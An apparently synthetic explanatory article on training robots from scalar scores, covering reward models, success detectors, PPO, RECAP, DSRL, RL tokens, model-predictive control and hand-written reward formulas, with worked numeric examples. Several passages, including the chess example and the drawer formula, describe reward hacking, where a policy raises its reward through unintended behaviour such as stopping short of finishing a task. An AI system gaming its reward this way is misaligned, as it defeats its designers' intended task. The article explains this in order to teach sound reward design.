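# Outcome-based supervision for robot learning: scalar rewards, success detectors from vision-language models, and reward functions written by language models

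## What it means to learn from a score

Outcome-based supervision trains a robot using a score for what it did, without giving it the correct actions. For example, an arm tries to put a mug on a shelf, a person or a program scores the attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the arm's controller so that later attempts score higher. The main alternative is imitation learning, in which a person steers the robot through the task and the controller learns to reproduce the person's commands. Developers often start with imitation and then use scores to improve the controller.

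A robot learns from a score when its training signal is a scalar, a single number that evaluates the robot's own execution of the task. The signal never includes the command that would have been right at any step. For example, a score of 0 for a failed grasp does not show whether the gripper closed too early or two centimetres too far to the left.

### The decision process

Researchers usually describe learning from a score as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, presents this process as a loop of discrete time steps. At each step, the learner receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and the world is in a new state. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about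 the past that affects the future. Camera images often leave out some of this information, such as a mug behind a closed door, so robotics papers tend to call them "observations" instead.

The chapter's robot example is an arm that picks up objects and puts them down. The states are joint angles and velocities, the actions are motor voltages, and the reward is +1 for each object placed, minus a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. The motors and the reward computation both count as part of the environment. The reward computation defines the task, so the learner must not be able to change it at will.

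A policy is the function that maps what the robot observes to what it does, often by giving each possible action a probability. A rollout is one recorded attempt by a policy at a task; papers also call it an episode or an execution. The return is what the learner tries to maximise, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the arm receives 1 on success and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, success at step 70 gives a return of 0.99⁶⁹ from the start, about 0.50, and success at step 35 gives about 0.71. With γ = 1, both attempts have a return of 1, so finishing sooner doesn't increase the return.

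The policy is now often a large neural network, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA) or a diffusion policy. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions; *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as frozen weights that map observations to actions. A diffusion policy produces actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise over several passes, guided by the current observation. Two other kinds of model are mostly used here to write reward functions or judge success. A large language model (LLM) learns from text to predict the next word or word fragment, and can follow instructions and write program code. A vision-language model (VLM) also reads images or video.

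### A demonstration and a score compared

*SpeedTuning* (2026) describes imitation learning as training that maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. If a robot arm accepts 7 numbers per step, such as six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper, a 70-step demonstration supplies 490 target numbers, each attached to the step where it applies. A yes-or-no score supplies at most one bit for the whole attempt. The 490 numbers are far from independent, because neighbouring commands resemble each other, but they still carry much more information than the score.

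Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of ways to fine-tune language models with less compute, makes the argument precise for policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of the actions in attempts that scored well. Each update depends on the unknown reward only through the score, so an episode cannot yield more information about the reward than the score contains. Supervised learning yields information roughly in proportion to the length of the example. A yes-or-no score can therefore provide at most one bit per episode, and a five-point grade at most about 2.3 bits. The yes-or-no score provides a full bit only when half the attempts succeed. It averages 0.08 bits when one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and zero when the policy never succeeds.

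Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy gradients. A method that also learns to predict its observations can learn more from the same episode. This matters for robots because every rollout records images and joint readings as well as a score.

The single bit also describes the attempt as a whole. If the mug slips at step 52 because of a poor grasp at step 18, all 70 actions get the same 0. Working out which step mattered, known as the credit assignment problem, requires comparing many attempts or using an extra model that predicts, partway through an attempt, how likely it is to succeed.

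The learner has to explore, because an action it never tries never gets a score. When successes are rare, the signal is also weak. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that if a fraction ε of attempts succeed and all others score zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of a policy-gradient update is at most √ε. At a success rate of 1%, this bound is 0.1. Averaging over n attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so it takes on the order of a hundred attempts for the signal to match the noise.

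A robot given only a success-or-failure signal can fail to learn anything. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) compared several methods on tasks for a simulated drone and arm. On the Unlock task, the standard algorithms PPO and SAC never succeeded, and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, succeeded 0.02% of the time. The new method succeeded 87.67% of the time. It trains a population of policies and optimises a graded measure of how close a trajectory comes to satisfying a formal specification of the task, so its success partly supports giving the learner more than a yes or no.

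Learning from a score also means that a policy can surpass its demonstrators, because the score can rank an attempt above anything a person has shown. A policy that only imitates is at best as good as its data. *SpeedTuning* trains one policy to do the task by imitating people, and uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy to choose how fast to execute the motions.

The strongest evidence from real robots comes from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLA on demonstrations, then improved it using its own scored rollouts and some human corrections. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, the number of successful executions per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. In a stricter test, the shirt's collar had to end up centred and facing upward, and the shirt started in a position from which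 the demonstration-trained policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Each comparison is with a policy trained on demonstrations, not with human operators, so the results are stronger evidence that the method improves on imitation than that it outperforms people.

### Five things that share the word "reward"

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what their outputs represent, because similar-looking outputs can mean different things. A number between 0 and 1 may be a probability of success, a fraction of the task completed or an expected return. The distinction matters when a robot undoes its own success. Suppose it is told to put a mug on the shelf. The mug is on the shelf at step 50, the arm's elbow knocks it back onto the table at step 60, and the attempt ends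 at step 70.

| Term | What it is | In the mug attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The rule that assigns the number the learner maximises | "1 if the mug is on the shelf at the end, otherwise 0" gives 0 |
| Reward model | A trained network that outputs a reward from observations and an instruction | Ideally 0, but perhaps 0.8 if the network credits the placement and misses the fall |
| Success detector | A function that answers yes or no to whether the task was completed | Yes if it sees only step 55, no if it sees step 70 |
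| Value function | A prediction of the future return from a situation, for a given policy | After the fall, high for a policy that can retrieve the mug in time, near 0 for one that cannot |
| Evaluation metric | The measure by which experimenters judge the finished policy | One failure in the reported success rate |

Some of these overlap. A reward model is a reward function that a network has learned, and a success detector becomes a reward function when a learner maximises its output. The value function is different because it is an expectation over what a particular policy will do next, so it changes when the policy improves even if the task stays the same. The advantage of an action, which many algorithms use, is how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted.

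Evaluation metrics need to be separate from the reward. If the same reward model is used to both train and evaluate a policy, behaviour that exploits the model's mistakes will raise the evaluation score. Careful experiments therefore report a ground-truth reward, which is the score that defines the task in that experiment, such as a simulator's own completion signal or a careful human label.

A success detector can score a failure as a success (a false positive) or a success as a failure (a false negative). How much these errors matter depends on how often the policy already succeeds. Suppose a detector mislabels 10% of failures and 10% of successes, and the policy succeeds in 10 attempts out of 100. The detector then scores 9 real successes and 9 failures as successes, so half of the attempts the policy learns from as successes are actually failures.

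### Sparse and dense, per step and per episode

A sparse reward arrives only at the end of an attempt or on success, while a dense reward varies during the attempt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a sparse reward cannot separate an action that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work. Dense rewards reduce this problem, but someone has to decide what counts as an advance. The textbook's example is a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

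Whether the score comes at every step or once per episode is a separate matter. Amin and colleagues give a reward of −1 at every step, 0 at the end of a successful episode and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The −1 is the same whatever the robot does, so the only judgement in these rewards is one human label per episode, marking success or failure. Their value function learns to predict, in effect, the number of steps left until success, so a mistake such as crumpling a folded shirt gets a negative advantage at that moment.

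*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes the reward itself dense. Each rollout still gets one binary label, but the reward at step t is the probability of eventual success given everything up to t. It might rise from 0.3 to 0.6 after a firm grasp and drop to 0.1 after a slip. A network learns this probability by adjusting each prediction towards the one a step later, and the last prediction towards the label. In the idealised case, this provably recovers the right probabilities. In the table's terms, this is a value function used as a reward, and its quality depends on how well the network predicts.

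A reward given once per episode can also be graded. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to score whole videos of three simulated manipulation tasks in three ways: success or failure, progress from 0 to 1, and progress on a five-point scale. They then trained policies on each score. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true binary signal, while the learned binary score did significantly worse. Since the true binary signal worked well, the problem was in learning to predict it. Plausibly, this is because a wrong binary answer turns a failure into a full success, whereas an error of one grade out of five misleads the policy less.

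### Cases at the boundary

Progress scores fit the definition, although "outcome" usually suggests the end of an attempt. A score of 0.5 halfway through an attempt evaluates what the robot has done so far without specifying an action. In practice, progress scores and success labels are easy to combine on one scale. *FLORA* (2026), a suite of open models for processing robot data, maps failure to 1, success to 5 and a partial success p to 1 + round(4p), so a half-completed task gets 3.

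Pairwise preferences are less straightforward. A judge who sees two rollouts and picks the better one has produced an ordering and no score. As Zhang and colleagues observe, developers usually have to convert it into a scalar before a learner can use it. The common tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each rollout a utility u and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If rollout A's utility is 1 higher than rollout B's, the judge prefers A about 73% of the time. Training finds the utilities that best explain the recorded choices, and the utility then serves as the reward, so preferences count as outcome-based supervision. Adding 10 to every utility changes no probability, so the utilities are meaningful only relative to each other, and the preferred rollout of a pair may still be a failure.

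Learning from human takeovers is imitation rather than learning from a score. In some of the training by Amin and colleagues, an expert watched the robot and took control when it went wrong. The algorithm marked every action in those segments as good without using the value function, though Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators do not always act optimally. For box assembly, each round of training combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included takeovers, so the gains on that task have two causes. Their T-shirt experiment better isolates the effect of learning from a score because it used no corrections. Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts raised throughput by 50%, although the policy had started from demonstrations. Few complete robot systems use only one training signal, so "outcome-based" is best read as a description of a signal rather than of a whole system.

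### Where the score comes from

The oldest source of scores is people, who label finished attempts by hand or write a formula over sensor readings, such as the distance between gripper and object. Lee and colleagues describe the labelling as labour-intensive and the formulas as brittle, and every new task needs new labels and formulas.

The second source is a reward function that an LLM writes as a program from a description of the task. Jena and colleagues treat such systems, including Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards, as a separate family. The program can be precise and open to inspection, but it needs the relevant quantities as variables. A simulator can supply a mug's exact position, for example, but this is usually unavailable in a real kitchen.

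Visual judges use camera images instead. The outcome model in *FLORA* receives the instruction and up to 64 frames from the whole video, always including the first and last, and returns a grade from 1 to 5. Such a judge does not need access to the state of the world and can grade a new task when given a new instruction. However, its perception errors carry over directly into the reward.

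## How reinforcement learning and planning turn a score into actions

A score ranks attempts, but a robot also needs a procedure that turns scores into motor commands. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters over many scored attempts, mostly in advance, until the policy outputs good actions directly. Model-predictive control (MPC) chooses actions while the robot is moving. It simulates short action sequences in a model of the world, executes the start of the best one, and plans again.

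### The policy gradient and PPO

Policy-gradient methods apply to policies that give each possible action a probability. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the most common estimator of the update as

g = average over steps of Â_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction to change them to make the action taken more likely. Â_t is an estimate of the advantage. If it is positive, the update makes the action more likely, and if negative, less likely. The formula contains no derivative of the reward or of the physics, so the reward can come from anything that produces a number, including a person pressing a button.

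Suppose a policy grasps a mug by the rim 80% of the time and by the handle 20% of the time. Rim grasps succeed in 50% of attempts and handle grasps in 90%. The policy then succeeds in 58% of attempts overall, so a handle grasp has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.58 = +0.32 and a rim grasp has −0.08. But the robot observes only one outcome per attempt. A handle grasp that happens to fail contributes 0 − 0.58 = −0.58 and makes the policy less likely to choose the handle, so updates must be averaged over many attempts to reliably favor handle grasps.

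Because attempts are expensive, it is tempting to take several update steps on the same batch. The estimator is only valid for the policy that collected the data, however, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps often change the policy so much that they ruin it. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), tracks the ratio ρ_t between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one. It maximises the average of

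min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

where "clip" holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a successful handle grasp from 0.20 to 0.24 improves the objective, and raising it further brings nothing more. For a failed rim grasp, the gain stops once the probability has dropped from 0.80 to 0.64. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided: if an update moves a probability in the wrong direction, the objective still counts the whole loss.

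Schulman and colleagues tested the effect on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without a limit on the update, the average score was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 gave 0.82. Penalising the difference between the old and new policies, an alternative discussed below, gave at most 0.74.

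PPO discards its batch of attempts after each round of updates and collects a new one. This is practical in a simulator that runs many copies of the robot at once, but on a real robot, collecting each new batch takes time and wears down the hardware.

### Spreading a final score over earlier actions

The policy gradient needs an advantage for every step, while the score may arrive only at the end. The value function V bridges the gap. The change in its prediction from one step to the next, plus any reward received in between, is the temporal-difference error:

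δ_t = R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)

In the mug example, a poor grasp at step 18 causes a slip at step 52. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and γ = 1. If the value function predicts a 60% chance of success before the grasp, 20% after it and 0 after the slip, the error is −0.4 at step 18, −0.2 at step 52 and zero at every other step. Most of the total error is therefore assigned to the grasp, even though nothing visibly goes wrong until 34 steps later.

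PPO implementations often combine these errors by generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues give as

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only steps 18 and 52 get a non-zero advantage, which is correct if the value function is accurate. With λ = 1, the advantage is the actual return minus V(S_t), so all of the first 18 steps get −0.6, including the harmless ones. This estimate depends less on the accuracy of the value function, but it needs more attempts to average out the noise. Values in between balance errors from the value function against noise.

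The value function learns from other attempts. If rollouts with a tilted grasp usually fail, the prediction drops when a tilted grasp appears. Amin and colleagues give the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that picks it up at the wrong angle may struggle only later, when inserting it, and a good value function should identify the grasp as the mistake. It can do so only if its input shows the angle. If the gripper hides the angle from every camera, the prediction will not drop until the insertion goes wrong, and the value function will identify the insertion as the mistake instead.

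### Reward minus a penalty for change

PPO's clipping is one way to keep a policy near its predecessor. Another is to subtract a penalty for the difference, and in this case the best possible policy has an exact formula. Consider a single situation, an old policy π₀ and a reward R(a) for each action. The new policy π should maximise

Σ_a π(a)R(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The probabilities must also add up to 1, a constraint that enters the calculation through a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

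R(a) − β( log( π(a) / π₀(a) ) + 1 ) + μ = 0

Solving for log π(a) gives log π₀(a) + R(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, yields

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_a π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β)

The new policy is the old one reweighted by exp(R/β). *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, gives the full derivation and shows that the maximum is unique because the objective is strictly concave. The same algebra applies when the actions are grasps instead of words. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

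β is the price of departing from the old policy, in units of reward. In the mug example, let R be each grasp's success rate, 0.9 for the handle and 0.5 for the rim. The reweighting multiplies the odds of a handle grasp by exp(0.4/β). With β = 1, the share of handle grasps rises from 20% to 27%. With β = 0.2 it rises to 65%, and with β = 0.05 to 99.9%. A very large β leaves the policy as it was, and a β near zero puts all the probability on the highest-scoring action.

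Under this formula, an action that the old policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward, so the starting policy must already produce the right behaviour at least occasionally. The formula also exponentiates errors in the reward. If a reward model overrates one grasp by 0.2 and β = 0.05, the odds of choosing that grasp are about 55 times too high.

For a task with many steps, the advantage under the old policy replaces the reward, and the target becomes π₀(a|o) exp(A(o,a)/β), where o is the observation. A method still has to train a large network to match this target.

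### RECAP: telling the policy which actions were good

Physical Intelligence published one such method, RECAP, in November 2025 and presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. RECAP stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", and the VLA trained with it is π*0.6. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale, and gives RECAP as an example.

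With the reward described earlier, −1 per step and a large penalty for failure, the value in a successful episode is minus the number of steps remaining. Amin and colleagues train a vision-language model with 670 million parameters to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction. The model outputs a probability distribution over 201 bins of possible returns, and the mean of that distribution is the value. Its training targets are the returns that episodes actually achieved. They acknowledge that a critic trained by temporal differences could be better, but found this version simple and very reliable.

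The advantage of a chunk of actions is the reward collected during the chunk, plus the value afterwards, minus the value before. Suppose the value is −60 before a 10-step chunk and −40 after it:

advantage = −10 + (−40) − (−60) = +10

The robot used 10 steps and came 20 steps closer to finishing. If the value afterwards had been −50, the advantage would be 0, since progress was exactly as fast as expected. If the arm had crumpled a folded shirt and the value had dropped to −80, the advantage would be −30. (In practice, the values are scaled to lie between −1 and 0, so that short and long tasks are comparable.)

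RECAP then converts each chunk's advantage into a text label in the VLA's input, which is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a task-specific threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The VLA trains on both positive and negative chunks, learning to reproduce the recorded actions given the images, the instruction and this label. During deployment, the label is always "positive". The policy runs as fast as before because it no longer needs the value function.

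Bayes' rule explains why this improves the policy. The probability of an action given a positive label is its original probability times how often that action earns a positive label, divided by a constant. Suppose 75% of handle grasps and 25% of rim grasps earned a positive label. Conditioning on a positive label then raises the share of handle grasps from 20% to 43%. This again reweights the old policy, but by each action's chance of being an improvement instead of by exp(A/β). The new policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old one if the advantages are exact, but not if they are learned.

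Training begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each target task, Amin and colleagues fine-tune on demonstrations with every label set to positive, let the robot practise, and retrain the value function and then the policy on all the data collected so far. Each round restarts from the pre-trained networks, because continuing from the previous round's networks risked gradual drift. A round takes about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre processor, but can take anywhere from 20 to 520.

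The test robot had two arms and three cameras and was controlled at 50 commands per second. Each task took 5 to 15 minutes. After the gains in throughput and reliability described earlier, the success rate was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In folding T-shirts and shorts, the first round brought the success rate above 90% and the second mainly made the robot faster. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second.

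The collar experiment described earlier is the clearest evidence that scores alone can remove a particular mistake, since nobody showed the robot what to do instead. The result is narrow, though, because the robot was tested from the same adversarial starting position it had practiced from.

Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. All three used the same robot data from folding T-shirts and shorts. Neither alternative improved much on the starting policy. AWR had a reasonable success rate but produced slow policies, perhaps because it largely ignores low-advantage data. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update. This may be because PPO needs the probability of each action, which a VLA that generates actions by gradually removing noise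 does not readily provide. PPO also had to learn from old data, which it handles poorly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how PPO would perform in a simulator with unlimited fresh attempts.

Other groups have since used modified versions of RECAP. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to a humanoid robot in retail, using the prefix "Advantage=True" or "Advantage=False". *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trains on data from 96 robots, uses RECAP as a baseline and labels only the frames above the 70th percentile of advantage as positive. *SimPT* (2026) points out a weakness in RECAP, which computes advantages on the same trajectories that trained the value function, so the value function may have memorised how they ended. A version with corrected and smoothed values inserted an Ethernet cable in 24 of 25 scenarios, including all 18 in which standard RECAP succeeded.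 Such comparisons depend on reimplementations. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that official RECAP code was unavailable, uses an open-source reproduction, and concludes that neither method has been shown to dominate.

RECAP still depends heavily on people to label outcomes, reset the scene between episodes and sometimes take over the controls. It relies on these takeovers and on the policy's randomness for exploration. Physical Intelligence has since announced *π0.7* (2026), which it describes as a single general-purpose model that performs as well as specialists fine-tuned for particular tasks.

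### DSRL: steering a frozen policy through its noise

Retraining a whole VLA takes a lot of resources, and sometimes the weights aren't available. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), which leaves the policy unchanged and learns which input noise to feed it.

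With a deterministic sampling method, a diffusion policy always converts the same observation and the same starting noise, a vector w, into the same action. One noise vector may lead to a rim grasp and another to a handle grasp. DSRL therefore treats w as the action and the frozen diffusion policy as part of the environment. A small second policy picks w, the diffusion policy converts it into motion, and the robot receives its reward as usual. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the small policy.

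The real-robot experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC). An actor-critic method trains two networks: a critic, which predicts the return from a state and an action, and an actor, which learns to choose actions with high predicted returns. SAC is also off-policy, meaning it stores old attempts in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them, whereas PPO discards them.

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, DSRL needed few attempts to improve. In a task where an arm puts a cube in a bowl, about 40 episodes raised the success rate from 2 out of 10 to 9 out of 10. RLPD, an established method that learns its own policy with the help of demonstrations, scored 0 out of 10 even when a person stepped in to correct it. Wagenmaker and colleagues then used DSRL to steer π0, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters. After 80 episodes, π0 switched on a toaster in 18 out of 20 attempts, up from 5. After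 65 episodes, it put a spoon on a plate in 19 out of 20, up from 15. The samples are small, so luck could explain part of the improvement on the spoon task, but the gains on the cube and toaster tasks are too large for that.

DSRL can only produce actions that some noise vector leads to. Like the KL penalty, this keeps the policy close to what people demonstrated, but DSRL has no β that could be adjusted to let it move further away. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that steering works as long as the base policy shows some task-solving behaviour, which it can do even with a success rate of zero. In simulated tests on fixed datasets, one base policy went from 0% to 88% success on a task that required manipulating several objects, while another stayed at 0% on a puzzle.

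### RL tokens: a small learner attached to a large model

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence published *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a method for the parts of a task that need the most precision, such as getting the tip of a screwdriver into the head of a small screw. The method trains a small actor and critic on top of a frozen VLA, which supplies the perception and a first proposal for each movement.

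The VLA's internal description of a scene is too large for a small network to learn from quickly. Xu and colleagues add an encoder that compresses it into one vector, the RL token, and a decoder that has to reconstruct the original description from that vector. This forces the token to retain most of the information. The actor receives the token, the robot's joint or hand position and the VLA's proposed actions ã. It then outputs its own chunk of ten actions a, trained to minimise

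−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the state (the token and the robot's position) and Q is the critic's prediction of the return. The second term keeps the actor near the VLA's proposal. It is closely related to the KL penalty: for two bell-shaped distributions with the same fixed spread, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. In half of the training examples, the actor doesn't see the proposal, so that it cannot simply learn to copy it.

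The reward is +1 when a human operator signals success. The operator also decides when the small policy takes over from the VLA, so practice concentrates on a critical phase of 5 to 20 seconds. At 50 commands per second, this phase contains 250 to 1,000 actions, but only 25 to 100 chunks of ten. With fewer steps, the critic can much more easily propagate the final score back to the start of the phase. When Xu and colleagues replaced the chunks with single actions, the policy could not reliably match the VLA it started from.

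In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), training took 400 to 1,000 episodes, or between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the critical phases became up to three times faster. After training, the median Ethernet insertion took 66 time steps (about 1.3 seconds), compared with 228 (4.6 seconds) for the original VLA and 146 (2.9 seconds) for people operating the robot remotely. A yes-or-no label can produce this speed-up because the discount gives earlier successes a higher value. The trained policy also learned to press and wiggle the plug when it caught on the edge of the port, which none of the demonstrations showed.

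On the Ethernet task, Xu and colleagues compared several methods given equal amounts of data. DSRL reached a success rate similar to the RL-token method's but was considerably slower, as expected, because it is confined to movements the VLA already makes. HIL-SERL and Probe-Learn-Distill, which choose one action at a time, failed to learn the task effectively. The set-up may partly explain HIL-SERL's failure, since its developers had run it at 10 commands per second and restricted the area in which the arm could move. Removing the penalty (β = 0) hurt the RL-token method more than any other change, because the actor then had to search all possible movements guided only by a critic with little training.

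### Model-predictive control

MPC can work without a learned policy. It needs a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward it can compute for predicted states. Control engineers usually write the reward as a cost to minimise, which only changes the sign.

Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, describe an open-source MPC system, MuJoCo MPC, which uses the physics simulator MuJoCo as its dynamics model. Its simplest planner repeats the following loop:

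1. Measure or estimate the current state.
2. Take the previous plan and create a number of copies with random changes.
3. Simulate the previous plan and each copy over a fixed period, the horizon, and add up the cost.
4. Keep the cheapest plan.
5. Execute the start of it, while the next round of planning begins from the new state.

Engineers call this a receding horizon, because the end of the planning period moves forward as time passes. If the plan covers one second and the robot replans every 20 milliseconds, it carries out only the first 2% of each plan. A push or an error in the model has a limited effect, because the next plan starts from the robot's actual state. Using the previous plan as a first guess for the next one also saves a great deal of computation. Howell and colleagues argue that it usually makes no sense to refine a plan for more than one round, because the state has changed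 by then.

A planner can use gradients instead of random changes. It calculates how a small change to each action would affect the total cost, then changes the whole sequence in the direction that lowers it. A more elaborate method, iLQG, also uses second derivatives to take better steps. Gradients are efficient when the cost changes smoothly, but contact is abrupt because a finger one millimetre away from a cube exerts no force on it. Random sampling doesn't need derivatives and handles such jumps better. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, where a language model writes the reward, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) accordingly use iLQG for a walking robot and random sampling for a robot hand.

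The cost in MuJoCo MPC is a weighted sum of terms that are small when the task is going well. The cost for making a simulated humanoid stand has six terms. For example, the difference between the actual and desired head height has a weight of 100, and motor effort has a weight of 0.025. With costs like this, Howell and colleagues had a humanoid stand up from the floor, a four-legged robot climb a steep slope and a robot hand turn a cube to a requested orientation. Planning took 1 to 20 milliseconds per update on a single CPU, and none of the behaviours required training. All the demonstrations were in simulation, where the exact state is known.

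MPC's main weakness is that it doesn't account for anything beyond the planning horizon. Suppose the cost is the distance between a mug and a shelf inside a closed cupboard. Moving the mug towards the door lowers the cost immediately, while putting the mug down to open the door raises the cost and pays off only after the horizon, so the planner will hold the mug against the door. A sparse reward is even less useful, because if no plan reaches success within the horizon, every plan gets the same score and the planner can't rank them. Howell and colleagues suggest adding a learned value function at the end of the horizon to estimate the remaining cost.

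### What each method asks of the reward

| | Reinforcement learning | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Mostly before deployment: about 200 GPU-hours per round for RECAP, far less for small add-on policies | During operation: 1 to 20 ms per plan in MuJoCo MPC |
| Data | Scored attempts: about 40 for DSRL's cube task, 400 to 1,000 for RL tokens | None for the task itself, if a dynamics model exists |
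| Dynamics model | Not required | Required, and much faster than real time |
| Reward | Any number for an attempt that took place, even one label at the end | A function of imagined states that varies within the horizon |
| Changing the task | More training, unless the policy already covers it | Change the cost terms and replan |

How often a method needs rewards, and for which situations, largely determines where they can come from. In RECAP, a person gives one judgement per episode, which may last 15 minutes. A planner that simulates 10 candidate plans of 50 steps each, 50 times a second, needs 25,000 reward evaluations every second, most of them for situations that never happen. A formula over the simulator's variables can be evaluated that quickly, but a person cannot keep up, and a vision-language model would need realistic images of every imagined state and would have to run far faster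 than such models do. Human labels and vision-language models therefore suit reinforcement learning better, while reward code written by people or language models can be used for either method.

The need for a dynamics model also limits planning. MuJoCo can simulate a humanoid 4,000 times faster than real time, but Howell and colleagues doubt that any simulation of cloth or fluids could run fast enough for planning. RECAP's laundry and espresso tasks involve these materials. Even with rigid objects, a real robot has to estimate their positions from its sensors before it can plan. With reinforcement learning, the robot avoids both problems by practising on the real objects, but this requires repeated attempts and people to reset the objects between them.

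MPC has an advantage over reinforcement learning while an engineer is still designing the reward. Changing a weight alters the simulated robot's behaviour immediately, so the engineer can spot a badly chosen term within seconds, whereas reinforcement learning may require a full round of training to reveal it. The engineer can then use the resulting motions as demonstrations to train a policy that, unlike MPC, doesn't need the simulator's exact state.

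A method that combines planning with learning still needs an informative reward. TD-MPC2 learns both a dynamics model and a value function that estimates the return beyond the planning horizon, but it almost never succeeded on the Unlock task described earlier. The value function can't reflect the value of steps that lead to success until the robot has succeeded at least once.

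## Rewards defined by people: formulas, sensors and labels

A manually specified reward is one that a person defines for a particular task. The person may write a formula over quantities such as the position of a drawer, which a simulator tracks exactly but a real robot has to measure, often with extra sensors. The person can also watch each attempt and label it a success or a failure, or label some images once and use them to train a small network, called a success classifier, that judges every attempt at that task. Labelling is often much easier than writing a formula because the person only has to recognise success, not state exactly what it is.

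### A formula for opening a drawer

Suppose a simulated arm should pull a drawer open by 200 mm. An engineer might write this reward for each step:

r_t = −0.01 d_t + w x_t − 0.02 F_t

Here d_t is the distance from the gripper to the handle in millimetres, x_t is the opening of the drawer in millimetres, and F_t is the pulling force in newtons. The first term rewards bringing the gripper close to the handle, the second rewards opening the drawer, and the third discourages yanking it. The engineer still has to choose the weight w.

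Assume the gripper has reached the handle and 100 steps remain. Pulling takes a force of 20 N and opens the drawer by 5 mm per step, so the drawer is fully open after 40 steps and then stays open without further force. Over the 100 steps, the opening term adds up to 16,100w and the force penalty to 16. Hovering at the handle gives a total reward of 0.

With w = 0.5, pulling earns 8,034. But if the simulator reports the opening in metres and the engineer overlooks this, the same weight is worth only 0.0005 per millimetre. Pulling then earns 8.05 − 16 = −7.95, and opening the drawer partway also loses. The best policy is to move to the handle and wait there.

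Even with the unit corrected, the reward can favor leaving the task unfinished. Suppose the simulator ends the episode when the drawer reaches 200 mm. Opening it fully then earns 2,034, because the rewards stop at step 40. A policy that stops pulling at 195 mm receives 97.5 at each of the 61 remaining steps and earns about 7,882. The formula gives reward for every step spent in a good state, so the policy earns more by staying in that state than by finishing the task.

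### Which extra rewards are safe

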